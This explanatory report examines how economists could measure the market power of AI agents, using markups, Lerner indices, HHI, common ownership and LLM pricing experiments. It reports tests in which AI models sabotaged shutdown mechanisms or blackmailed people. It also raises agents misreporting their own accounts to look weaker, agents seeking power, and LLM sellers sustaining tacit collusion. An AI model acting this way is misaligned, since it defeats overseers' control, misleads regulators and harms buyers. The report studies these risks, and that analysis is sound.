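Suppose an AI agent runs a firm that has revenue of 100 and spends 40 on compute. The output elasticity of compute is 0.6, so using 1% more compute costs the firm 0.4 and produces 0.6% more output, which is worth 0.6 at the current price. The markup is the value of the extra output divided by its cost, 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the Lerner index is one third.

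The formula works only for a variable input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation* (De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti, 2025) defines this as an input that the firm chooses in each period to minimise costs, taking its price as given. The firm must be able to change the amount without extra expense and must choose it without considering later periods. Most disputes about markups concern either these conditions or the output elasticity.

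### Did markups rise from 21% to 61%?

The best-known markup estimates come from Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, who applied the production approach to listed US companies in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020). They found that the average markup over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. These markups correspond to Lerner indices of 0.17 and 0.38. The typical company's markup changed little. The average rose because companies that already had high markups raised them further and gained sales.

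They used the cost of goods sold, which covers the direct costs of production, as their variable input. In 2018 James Traina objected that this measure leaves out marketing and management, which had become a larger part of companies' costs. If a company spends less on its factory and more on its sales team, its direct costs fall as a share of revenue and its estimated markup rises, even if its prices and total costs have not changed. When Traina included these expenses, the estimated markup rose only modestly. De Loecker and co-authors treat them mainly as overhead, which does not vary with output. Each side is probably right about some of the spending, since a salesperson's commission varies with sales and a head-office lawyer's salary doesn't.

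Susanto Basu argued in 2019 that the larger markup estimates imply implausible profits or economies of scale. Suppose marginal cost is $1 and the price is $1.61. De Loecker and co-authors put average profits at about 8% of sales, which leaves an average cost of $1.48, or 48% above marginal cost. That is a large gap for an economy full of shops and factories, though it would be unremarkable for an AI developer that spends billions on research before selling anything.

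In 2021 Steve Bond and co-authors raised a more basic objection. Company accounts record revenue but not the quantity of output, and the two behave differently when a firm has market power. In the AI-run firm, 1% more compute produces 0.6% more output. But the firm faces a demand elasticity of 3, so it must cut its price by about 0.2% to sell the extra output, and its revenue rises by only 0.4%. A researcher who mistook this revenue elasticity for the output elasticity would get a markup of 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. The estimate would be 1 whatever the true markup was, because a profit-maximising firm keeps buying an input until the last dollar spent on it brings in one dollar of revenue.

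De Ridder and colleagues reply that the usual statistical methods seldom produce the pure revenue elasticity. The estimate tends to fall between the revenue and output elasticities, at 0.5 for instance, which would give the AI-run firm a markup of 1.25. Markups estimated this way are wrong, but they tend to be higher for firms whose true markups are higher. In simulations with known markups, estimates made without price data had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values. For French manufacturers, whose output quantities the researchers could observe, markups estimated from revenue had a correlation of 0.63 with those estimated from quantity, and changes in the two over time had a correlation of 0.80.

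The version published in *Econometrica*, De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2026), supports using financial data to measure trends in markups and differences between firms, but not the average level. If so, the rise that De Loecker and co-authors found is more credible than their estimated levels of 21% and 61%. This answers Bond's objection but not Traina's, because the measured trend can still be wrong if researchers have misclassified a growing category of costs.

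The defence also depends on firms having similar output elasticities, and AI agents may not meet this condition. A shop run by people uses more labour and a shop run by an agent uses more compute, so applying one elasticity to both could make their markups appear to differ when they don't. A better model could also change a shop's elasticity from one year to the next. Comparing agents that run similar shops on similar models would be safer than comparing agents with people.

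### Which compute is variable?

The AI-run firm has a markup of 1.5 if all its compute is variable. If an accountant instead classifies half the compute as fixed, variable compute falls to 20, or 20% of revenue. With the elasticity still at 0.6, the markup rises to 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and the Lerner index doubles to two thirds, even though the firm's prices, customers and bank balance haven't changed.

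A careful researcher would re-estimate the elasticity for the narrower input and probably get a lower number. An elasticity of 0.3 would bring the markup back to 1.5. But estimating an elasticity requires data on many firms or many periods, and someone monitoring a new kind of agent may have neither.

Computers that the firm has leased for five years are a fixed cost, while computing time that it buys by the hour to answer customers is a variable cost. Compute is harder to classify when it both serves customers and improves the agent. For example, an agent that spends an hour on a customer's complaint may save what it learned and handle the next hundred complaints better. Developers have the same problem on a larger scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, describes the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which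 means using AI to build better AI.

Compute of this kind does not count as a variable input, because the firm chooses it with later periods in mind. Neither 1.5 nor 3 is therefore a reliable markup. Marginal cost also becomes ambiguous. If answering a customer uses $8 of compute but teaches the agent something worth $3 in future, the true cost of the answer is $5. At a price of $8, the markup is then 1.6, rather than the 1 implied by a cost of $8.

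One way around this is to use spending on stock as the variable input instead of compute, since a shop buys candles roughly as it sells them. But an agent that sells advice or software has no stock. An agent that keeps its own books could also classify its spending in the way that makes it look weaker. In the example, relabelling training as customer service would cut the measured markup from 3 to 1.5.

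### Development costs and falling prices

Hovenkamp considers price-cost margins technically more correct than market shares but hard to apply to digital products. Their marginal costs are low or zero, so the Lerner index is close to 1 for nearly every successful product. Firms also have to recover their development costs, and Hovenkamp sees no workable way to include those costs while the product is still on sale.

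Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model and then sells access at $10 per unit, with a marginal cost of $1. Its Lerner index is 0.9 regardless of how many units it sells. If it sells 50 million units, the development cost is $20 per unit, and the company loses $550 million. If it sells 500 million, the development cost is $2 per unit, and the company makes $3.5 billion. Nobody knows total sales until the product's life is over. Customers of digital products can move to rivals quickly, so a company with a high margin and a large share today may never sell 500 million units.

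Hovenkamp sees some promise in treating a fall in quality like a rise in price. In an earlier article, *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power* (2025), Hovenkamp notes that market shares and margins can contradict each other. Courts require a market share well above 50%, so only one firm can be a monopolist, but margins can identify two or more "monopolists" in the same market. This is awkward for a court but less of a problem for measuring the power of AI agents, since several agents can be powerful at once.

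The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A developer's Lerner index could have fallen or risen over that period, depending on how much its marginal cost fell. Suppose a developer charged $10 at the start and its marginal cost was $8, for a Lerner index of 0.2. After an 80% cut, the price is $2. If marginal cost fell by 75%, it is also $2, and the index is 0. If marginal cost fell by 90%, it is $0.80, and the index is 0.6.

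The OECD also notes that customers may not be paying less overall, because agents use far more tokens per task. If a task takes 20 times as many tokens at a fifth of the price, the bill is four times as high.

### What AI developers' accounts disclose

The figures below describe AI developers. They don't show what the agents built on their models earn.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), with the US securities regulator on October 26, ahead of a planned share sale. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, excluded share-based pay and other non-cash charges and calculated an operating profit of 10% of revenue. An amended filing added the third quarter, with revenue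 of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, cites The Information for figures from documents OpenAI gave to shareholders. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion and providing its services cost $3.5 billion, mostly for running its models. Research and development cost another $8.6 billion, and the operating loss was $9.3 billion.

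| Company and period | Margin | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Revenue minus compute and infrastructure | 45% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Adjusted operating margin | 10% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Operating margin | −4% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Operating margin | −3% |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | Gross margin | 39% |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | Operating margin | −163% |

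None of these is a Lerner index. OpenAI's gross margin probably comes closest, because it excludes research costs. OpenAI spent about 61 cents of each dollar of revenue on providing the service, which suggests that marginal costs for AI models are not close to zero, unlike those for much other software. Hovenkamp's point about development costs fits AI developers better than his point about marginal costs.

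Even a gross margin is based on average cost, which can differ greatly from the cost of one more unit. One of the two main causes Anthropic gave for its third-quarter loss was $5.0 billion of compute that it had rented at short notice for much more than it pays under its multi-year contracts. If it served its last customers on this compute, its marginal cost was above its average cost, and its gross margin overstated its markup over marginal cost.

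In a slump, the Lerner index would make the opposite error and overstate Anthropic's economic power. Tully reports that about 70% of Anthropic's large compute deals, by value, are non-cancellable. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers, however, can leave at any time. If many of them left, Anthropic would have idle computers that it still had to pay for, and answering one more request would cost almost nothing. Its Lerner index could then approach 1 while it was losing customers and money.

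The production approach doesn't remove the problem. Sacra puts Anthropic's third-quarter compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion, and warns that comparing it with revenue "does not establish a gross margin" because some of the spending wasn't for serving customers. Outsiders don't know the output elasticity either. If it were 0.6, as in the example, the markup would be about 1.03 if all this spending counted as variable and about 2.03 if only the short-term compute did.

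Accounting categories matter just as much. The other item behind Anthropic's loss was a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Without it, the company would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, but its power over customers would have been the same. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). In 2025 OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of its payments to Microsoft as research and development and $6.05 billion as the cost of providing its services (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*). Counting a fifth of the research payments as service costs instead would have lowered OpenAI's gross margin by 16 percentage points.

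Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher margin, 85%. Anthropic spent 55% of its first-half revenue on compute and infrastructure, so the 85% figure presumably leaves out most of that spending or covers only part of the business.

### High margins without power, and power without margins

Suppose every shop in a district sells candles for $12. Rivals match any price cut, and customers leave any shop that charges more. An AI agent takes over one of the shops and cuts its marginal cost from $8 to $4. The shop's Lerner index rises from one third to two thirds, and its markup rises from 1.5 to 3. The agent now earns more on each candle, but it has gained no power over buyers, who would still leave if it charged $12.50.

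The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose an agent-run firm has revenue of 100 and spends 40 on serving customers. It spends the other 60 on training, new shops and more staff, so it reports no profit. A correctly measured Lerner index would be 0.6, because the 60 isn't part of the cost of serving customers. But an outsider who sees only the accounts could easily think the firm is struggling. An agent that wanted more power would have good reason to run its business this way, because extra compute and staff would add more to its power than money in the bank.

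The agent could also invest by charging less. If it cut its price to marginal cost to attract customers, even a perfectly measured Lerner index would be zero while its customer base grew. A low margin can also mean that the agent is bad at business. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 took nearly all the orders but lost more money than a rival that sold nothing. Its margins alone would not show whether it was building a market position or wasting its capital.

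### Power over workers and suppliers

Market power on the buying side, called buyer power, is the ability to push the price of an input below what that input adds to revenue. When the input is labour, economists call the gap a wage markdown.

An employer can pay less than workers add to revenue if few of them would leave over a pay cut. The elasticity of labour supply, θ, is the percentage by which an employer's workforce shrinks when it cuts wages by 1%. If the employer pays everyone the same wage w, hiring one more person means paying that person w and also giving everyone else a small raise. The full cost of the extra worker is w(1 + 1/θ). A profit-maximising employer hires until this equals the revenue that the last worker adds, R:

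R / w = 1 + 1/θ

If the last worker adds $30 an hour and θ is 4, the ratio is 1.25 and the wage is $24. If workers could switch jobs freely, θ would be very large, and the wage would be close to $30. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated in 2022 that the ratio was 1.53 at the average US manufacturing plant, which means workers received about 65 cents of each extra dollar they brought in.

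Buyer power can distort markup estimates. De Ridder and colleagues show that if a firm has power over the price of its variable input, the production approach yields the markup multiplied by the ratio of the input's marginal revenue product to its price. If a firm's markup is 1.5 and this ratio is 1.25 for labour, researchers who use labour as the input would estimate a markup of 1.875, so some of the firm's power over workers would look like power over customers. Researchers can separate the two by using a second input whose price the firm can't influence, such as electricity. They would then estimate the correct markup of 1.5, and could divide 1.875 by 1.5 to get the labour ratio of 1.25.

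An agent's market share and markup as a seller can leave out its power as a buyer entirely. An agent that hired thousands of people to label images could have great influence over their pay while selling its product in a crowded market. Online workers may be especially vulnerable to this power. In 2020, Arindrajit Dube and co-authors estimated a labour supply elasticity of only about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, even though workers there can easily switch between employers. At that elasticity, an employer that cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of its workers.

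The labour supply elasticity is probably the economic measure closest to the power over people that worries safety researchers, because it shows how many workers would accept lower pay. But it covers only pay, and an agent could pay the full competitive wage and still decide who works, when and on what. For Luna's workers, even the pay measure may reflect Andon Labs' power rather than Luna's, because Andon Labs guarantees their wages.

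## Whose power is measured when an AI agent trades?

Market shares and the HHI depend on what counts as one seller, and competition authorities normally treat each firm as one. Suppose four candle shops each have 25% of a district's sales. The HHI is 2,500, and with an elasticity of 2, Cournot's model predicts an average margin of 12.5%. The four owners then hand their pricing to AI agents that all run on the same model. If the copies act as a single decision-maker, buyers in effect face one seller, so the HHI is 10,000 and the predicted margin is 50%. If each copy tries to outsell the others, the HHI is still 2,500.

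The sales figures are the same in both cases, but the copies behave differently towards each other. Anyone calculating an HHI has to decide which case applies before squaring the shares.

### Five possible units

An analyst could count each running copy, meaning one instance of a model at work with its own instructions and memory. The analyst could also count all copies of a model together, or count the businesses that deploy the agents, the owners of those businesses, or the developers of the models. Suppose one investor owns two of the four shops, three of the four agents run on the same model, and one developer made both models. The HHI then depends on the unit:

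| Unit | Who is assumed to decide | Who is assumed to keep the proceeds | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Each copy, independently | The copy, through the budget it controls | 2,500 |
| Deploying business | The shop's managers, using the agent as a tool | The shop | 2,500 |
| Owner | The investors behind the shops | The investors | 3,750 |
| Model | All copies, acting as one | The copies, from a common pool | 6,250 |
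| Developer | The developer, through training | The developer | 10,000 |

Competition law usually treats a business and its owner as a single unit. In 1984, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about the steel-tubing company Copperweld that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single enterprise and cannot conspire with each other. This makes sense because the parent directs the subsidiary and receives its profits.

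When an AI agent trades, often one party makes the decisions and another keeps the money. Copies of a model may make similar decisions, but they don't pool their money. The developer collects fees but doesn't normally set the price of candles, so the figure of 10,000 would be badly misleading unless the developer's training determined prices. Counting AI suppliers by company or by country raises a similar question about who acts together.

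### Overlapping ownership

Economists have faced a similar problem with investment funds that own shares in competing companies. The companies are separate, but an investor with a stake in all of them may not want them to compete hard. The modified HHI comes from a framework for analysing such stakes in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000).

In Cournot's model, each firm maximises its own profit. Now suppose that firm j also cares about the profit of each rival k, and gives it a weight λⱼₖ. With a weight of 0, it ignores the rival's profit. With a weight of 1, it values a dollar of the rival's profit as much as a dollar of its own. When firm j produces one more unit, it pushes down the price that its rivals receive too, and it now counts part of their loss:

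P + (qⱼ + Σ λⱼₖqₖ)P′ − cⱼ = 0

Here the sum covers all the rivals. The same steps as in the standard model give the firm's Lerner index:

Lⱼ = (sⱼ + Σ λⱼₖsₖ) / ε

Weighting each firm's index by its market share and adding them up gives an average margin equal to the modified HHI (MHHI) divided by the elasticity, where:

MHHI = HHI + Σ λⱼₖsⱼsₖ

This last sum covers every pair of different firms, counted in both directions. Four equal shops make 12 such pairs, and the product of the shares in each pair is 25 × 25 = 625. If every weight equals λ, the MHHI is 2,500 + 7,500λ. It is 2,500 when the shops ignore each other's profits (λ = 0), 6,250 when λ is one half, and 10,000 when they act as a single firm (λ = 1).

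The profit weight λ depends on who owns the firms and who controls them. Let βᵢₖ be the fraction of firm k's profit that goes to investor i. Let γᵢⱼ be investor i's control weight in firm j, meaning how much the firm's managers take that investor's interests into account. Then:

λⱼₖ = Σ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ / Σ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ

Both sums are over investors, each weighted by their control over firm j. The top adds up how much they gain from firm k's profit, and the bottom how much they gain from firm j's own profit.

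Suppose a fund owns 20% of each candle shop and each shop's founder owns the other 80%. If the founders make all the decisions, λ is 0 and the MHHI is 2,500. If control is proportional to ownership, λ is 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.06, and the MHHI is about 2,940. Now suppose the fund keeps its 20% stakes, but the founders sell their shares to thousands of small investors who each own a tiny part of one shop. If control is still proportional to ownership, λ is close to 1 and the MHHI is almost 10,000, because the fund's stake in each shop is far larger than any other investor's.

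Share registers show who owns what, but control weights are mostly assumptions. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, says it is unsettled how ownership translates into control and argues that the best-known empirical work is not well tied to theory. O'Brien also discusses investors with shares in many industries. Such an investor may gain little from expensive plane tickets if its other companies buy them.

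### The dispute over airline fares

The best-known empirical work is about US airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014) found that common ownership added about 2,000 points to concentration, ten times the increase that competition authorities then presumed likely to enhance market power. Ticket prices on a route tended to rise when common ownership on that route rose.

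This correlation is hard to interpret because the added term contains market shares as well as profit weights. Shares and fares can move together for reasons unrelated to ownership, for example when an airline leaves a route and the remaining ones raise their prices. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, tried to separate the effect of ownership from that of market shares. They fixed each airline's share at its level in one quarter and let ownership vary. The correlation with prices disappeared, and they concluded that it had come from market shares.

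Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"*, replied that this test didn't hold market shares fixed. When an airline left a route, the critics set its share to zero but left the others unchanged, so the shares no longer added to 100%. On a route with four equal airlines and equal profit weights, one departure would halve the critics' measure even if no investor had bought or sold any stock. Azar and colleagues built a measure that tracked ownership changes only among airlines present in both periods. When it rose by 0.1, fares were 0.6% to 0.9% higher.

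The reply seriously weakens the critics' main test. But a link between ownership and fares doesn't prove that ownership caused the higher fares, and Azar and colleagues note that they never claimed the original correlation was causal. Dennis and colleagues also found that the results depend on how one measures investors' control. If the right measure of control is uncertain for airlines, whose shareholders and voting rights are public, it will be even harder to determine for AI agents.

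### When the link is training instead of profit

If the four candle shops share an AI model but no investor, the ownership formula sets every profit weight to zero. The MHHI is then 2,500, even if the four copies charge the monopoly price.

Copies could keep prices high without caring about each other's profits. Suppose one copy considers cutting its price from $12 to $11. If it expects the other three to reason the same way and cut their prices too, it will expect to gain few customers from them, so it has little reason to cut. It then behaves as if λ were close to 1. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical result by Moshe Tennenholtz showing that agents that can read each other's source code can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once, where ordinary players would each do better by betraying the other.

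Researchers could replace the ownership formula by inferring λ from prices. If each shop gives all its rivals the same weight, rearranging the formula for the Lerner index gives:

λ = (εL − s) / (1 − s)

With a share of 25%, an elasticity (ε) of 2 and a Lerner index (L) of 20%, λ is 0.2 and the MHHI is 4,000. This calculation is circular because, with equal shops, the MHHI is always 10,000 × ε × L, which is only the margin the researchers have already measured, rescaled by the elasticity. The method also counts every source of high margins as an effect of the shared model, so four human shopkeepers who had agreed on a price would get the same MHHI if their margin were the same.

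Another option is to give the copies identical information and check how often they choose the same price, but similar decisions are not necessarily coordinated. Four unrelated shopkeepers would all raise their prices if wax became more expensive. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent in different firms could make the same mistakes at the same time, so the errors wouldn't cancel out. If all four copies underestimated demand and charged too little, their decisions would be perfectly correlated, but they would lose money and gain no power over buyers.

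A better test is to replace one shop's agent with a different model, keep the shop's costs and instructions the same, and see whether prices fall. Experiments that compare same-model markets with mixed-model ones are similar. To run this test in a real market, a regulator would need access to several competing firms at once.

A shared model can also create a profit link through its developer. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a developer might sell agents that are good at keeping prices high, which they call "backdoor collusion". Suppose the developer takes the same percentage of every shop's profit and its training fully determines the prices. The developer then has all the control weight, and λ is 1 whether its cut is 1% or 30%. In this case the developer is the right unit to measure, and the power belongs to it rather than to the agents. A developer that charges by the token has less to gain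 from high candle prices.

### Owning nothing and directing a budget

Luna decides how to spend Andon Market's budget, but Andon Labs owns the shop, so any sales, market share or markup belongs to Andon Labs in the accounts. The same would be true of an agent that directed far more money. If an agent managed purchasing for 50 shops that each spent $1 million a year, it would direct $50 million a year while owning nothing, and the accounts would show 50 ordinary shops with no sign of the agent's role.

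The gap between legal title and effective control is much older than AI. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described it in 1932 in large US corporations, where scattered shareholders owned the company but managers ran it. Competition authorities can mostly ignore the gap, because buyers face the same seller whether managers or shareholders are in charge. But it matters to people worried about power-seeking AI, because their concern is who is in charge.

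Control can also be partial. *Common Ownership and Minority Shareholding* argues that small, diversified shareholdings that look passive can still give investors "competitive influence" without legal control. An agent that only recommends prices might have similar influence if its owner accepts nearly every recommendation. The proportion of recommendations that the owner changes would help measure this influence, although a low proportion could also mean that the agent predicts well what the owner wants.

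The law could make some of this power easier to see. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make agents accountable. One is to register each agent to a person or company legally responsible for its actions. All the money would then stay in that person's or company's accounts. The other is to give agents legal personhood, with assets in their own name that a court could seize. Legal personhood would let economists measure an agent's wealth and market share directly, but they would still miss any budgets it managed for others.

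### Does the power belong to whoever can dismiss the agent?

An owner who can switch off an agent at any time seems to hold the power, even if the agent makes the day-to-day decisions. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Agentic Inequality*. They call agents "autonomous delegates" and study how unequal access to them could widen power differences between people and between organisations. One of their three dimensions of inequality is the number of agents someone can deploy. On this view, agents are part of a company's resources, and a company with 10,000 agents is more powerful than one with ten.

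This fits Luna well, since Andon Labs supplies its budget and could close the shop.

The right to dismiss an agent gives an owner less control when the agent is expensive to replace. If replacing it would cost a shop $20,000 in lost sales and disruption, an owner who cares only about money will keep it even if its bad decisions cost almost that much. The replacement cost is likely to grow as the agent learns which suppliers are reliable and the staff get used to working with it. The owner also has to notice a bad decision before dismissing the agent for it. Hadfield and Koh point out that people are giving agents increasingly general instructions and that it is unclear how reliably users will be able to control what agents do.

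Dismissal also matters less if the replacement is another copy of the same model. The new copy may lack the old one's memory, but it will probably have the same tendencies. If a thousand owners use the same model, each can dismiss only their own copy. Competition may stop them from doing even that. If the agents run shops for 10% less than human managers, an owner who is alone in switching to a human manager has to compete with 999 cheaper rivals.

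The developer of a closed model has a broader power to dismiss agents, because it can change or withdraw every copy it hosts. Nobody can do this for every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Other companies can stop particular agents. Sharp and colleagues describe cloud providers, financial institutions and major software platforms as gatekeepers, because agents need access to their systems. A bank that blocks an agent's debit card may stop it faster than the owner could.

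All this assumes that the agent doesn't resist being shut down. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. An agent that could reliably resist shutdown outside a test would hold power in its own right, although its sales would still appear in its owner's accounts.

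### One agent, many jobs

A plumber can be in only one house at a time, so no single plumber can do most of a city's repairs. But the owner of a successful AI agent can start another copy for the price of the compute, so the choice of unit, such as copy or model, matters much more for agents than for human workers. If 1,000 copies of one agent each do a thousandth of the work on a job platform, the HHI is 10 when counted by copy and 10,000 when counted by model.

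In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) studied the effect of taking many jobs at once in a simulated labour market called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform ranks the bids by price and by the agent's public reputation for that type of task. Good work improves the agent's reputation and its chance of winning later jobs. A capacity limit sets how many jobs one agent can do per round.

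To isolate the effect of these rules, the researchers used simple, randomly acting agents instead of language models. They raised the capacity limit from one job to eight and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal amounts of work and close to 1 when one agent out of many gets it all. When the jobs needed similar skills, a higher limit sharply increased the Gini coefficient, because the agents with the best reputations took more of the work. When the jobs needed many different skills, the increase was much smaller, because agents could specialise. In a market where agents could do several jobs at once, the coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of skill to 0.24 with 64.

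Agents that act at random have no goals, so the rules alone caused the concentration in this market. A rise in one agent's share after it gained the ability to copy itself therefore wouldn't show that it was seeking power.

The Gini coefficient also doesn't show whether one agent dominates. With 100 agents, it is 0.70 both when 30 of them share all the work equally (an HHI of about 330) and when one agent has 71% of the work and the other 99 share the rest equally (an HHI of about 5,050). Chiu and colleagues say that a single agent can dominate when there is only one skill, but a coefficient of 0.70 alone can't establish that one does.

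They also ran markets with eight language models and two agents that followed fixed rules. Each round had 16 jobs, and no agent could do more than three (19%). The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B earned 15.0% of the total income and GPT-5 earned 14.2%. The average shares give an HHI of about 1,150, only slightly above the minimum of 1,000 for ten sellers, though averaging over ten runs hides some of the concentration within each run. GPT-OSS-120B won work in about 93% of its attempts, mainly by bidding low, so it would probably have done more jobs without the three-job limit.

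In another experiment, all the language-model agents ran on GPT-5 and differed only in their prompts. Agents told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead earned an average market share of 14.3%, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for agents with two standard prompts. Counting sellers by model would merge these agents into one, even though they bid against each other and some did much better than others. Shared training alone is a poor reason to treat copies of a model as a single decision-maker.

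Chiu and colleagues include capacity limits among the tools platforms could use to limit concentration. But a platform that allows three jobs per agent has to decide what counts as one agent. If it counts accounts, an owner can open ten and run the same agent on each. New accounts in AI-Work start with roughly the average reputation, so the copies would start without the original's advantage and rebuild it job by job. If the platform counts models instead, the limit would stop thousands of unrelated businesses from using the same popular model.

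## What happens when AI agents are measured in market experiments?

In a simulated market, researchers choose the sellers' costs and the buyers' demand, so they can calculate what the sellers would earn if they competed and what they would earn if one company ran them all. They can then see where the AI agents' earnings fall between the two. They can also replace one seller's model with another and rerun the market.

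### The standard pricing game

Most of these experiments use a game that Emilio Calvano and co-authors adopted in 2020 to study pricing algorithms. In every round, each seller sets a price without talking to the others, and each potential buyer chooses one seller's product or buys nothing. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a version with four sellers and a marginal cost of $1. If seller i charges pᵢ, the fraction of buyers it serves is:

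qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ) / 0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ) / 0.25))

The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 0.25 for how much buyers' tastes differ, and the 1 for the option of buying nothing. The sum covers all four sellers.

With this demand, a seller that cares only about its own profit does best with a margin of:

p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q)

A company that owned all four sellers would use the same formula, but with q as the combined fraction for all four, because it loses nothing when a customer switches between its own products. Solving the two equations gives a competitive price of $1.33 and a monopoly price of $2.05. With 100 potential buyers, each seller earns $8.15 a round at the competitive price and $20.11 at the monopoly price.

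The profit-gain index places the sellers' actual profit on this scale:

profit-gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the four sellers earn $15 each, the index is (15 − 8.15) / (20.11 − 8.15) = 0.57, so their earnings are a little more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The HHI can't distinguish competitive pricing from monopoly pricing. Four equal sellers each have 25% of sales at either price, so the HHI is 2,500 in both cases. If all four charge the monopoly price and one then cuts its price to $1.50, its profit rises from $20 to $34, while each rival's falls to $8. The price-cutter now has 75% of sales, and the HHI rises to about 5,900 because a seller has started to compete. The Lerner index, which is the margin as a fraction of the price, does better here, since it is 0.25 at the competitive price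 and 0.51 at the monopoly price.

The sellers in Calvano and co-authors' experiments were simple programs that learned by trial and error. They ended up charging more than the competitive price, and they punished rivals that undercut them before returning to the high price. Economists call this tacit collusion because it keeps prices high without an explicit agreement. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set the prices instead, with a short instruction to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds, though how far they rose depended on small details of the instruction's wording.

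### Low profits at very high prices

Lee tested four models, each from the cheapest tier its developer offered: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee gave the agents their costs but not the demand function. Lee ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds. The table shows eight combinations.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit-gain index | Markets where prices settled |
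|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT markets have the lowest index and the highest average price. In 14 of the 20 GPT markets, prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20, where most potential buyers bought nothing. In four of the Gemini markets, prices stayed at $3.00, the price every Gemini agent had opened with. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half of the competitive profit.

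At $3.00 the profit-gain index is about −0.40, and it would be the same if all four sellers charged $1.14. The index alone doesn't show whether buyers are getting a bargain or paying far too much, so Lee also reports prices. The Lerner index is misleading in a different way. It reaches 0.67 at $3.00, higher than at the monopoly price, even though the sellers are gaining very little money.

### Do copies of one model act as one seller?

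The index ranged from −0.15 to 0.79 in the four same-model markets. It would have been close to 1 in all four if copies of a model automatically acted as a single decision-maker. The highest index of any market came from a mixture of Gemini and Claude. The index averaged 0.40 in markets with one model and 0.31 in markets with several, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The effects of particular mixtures are uncertain too. Only the low index of the market with one of each model remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures, and on only one of two statistical tests. But the results give little support to counting agents that run on the same model as one seller. That method would assign an HHI of 10,000 to the four GPT agents, which never settled on a price, and 5,000 to the Gemini and Claude agents, which came close to the monopoly profit.

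The agent that raised the price often earned less profit than a competitor. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents $1.79. The lower price brought the DeepSeek agents more customers, and their profit-gain index was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. The gap lasted because the Gemini agents seldom retaliated. After round 30, they responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time. At these average prices, Gemini has a higher Lerner index than DeepSeek (0.46 against 0.44), so ranking the agents by margin would put Gemini first even though it earned less profit.

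The same model can also behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher game in which the cheapest seller gets every buyer. Most of the standard learning algorithms they tested ended up pricing near marginal cost. Language-model agents that set one price per round and saw the full history of rivals' prices kept prices high when they played against copies of themselves. But agents that received a summary of past results and every 25 rounds chose a range of prices and a probability for each moved toward the competitive price.

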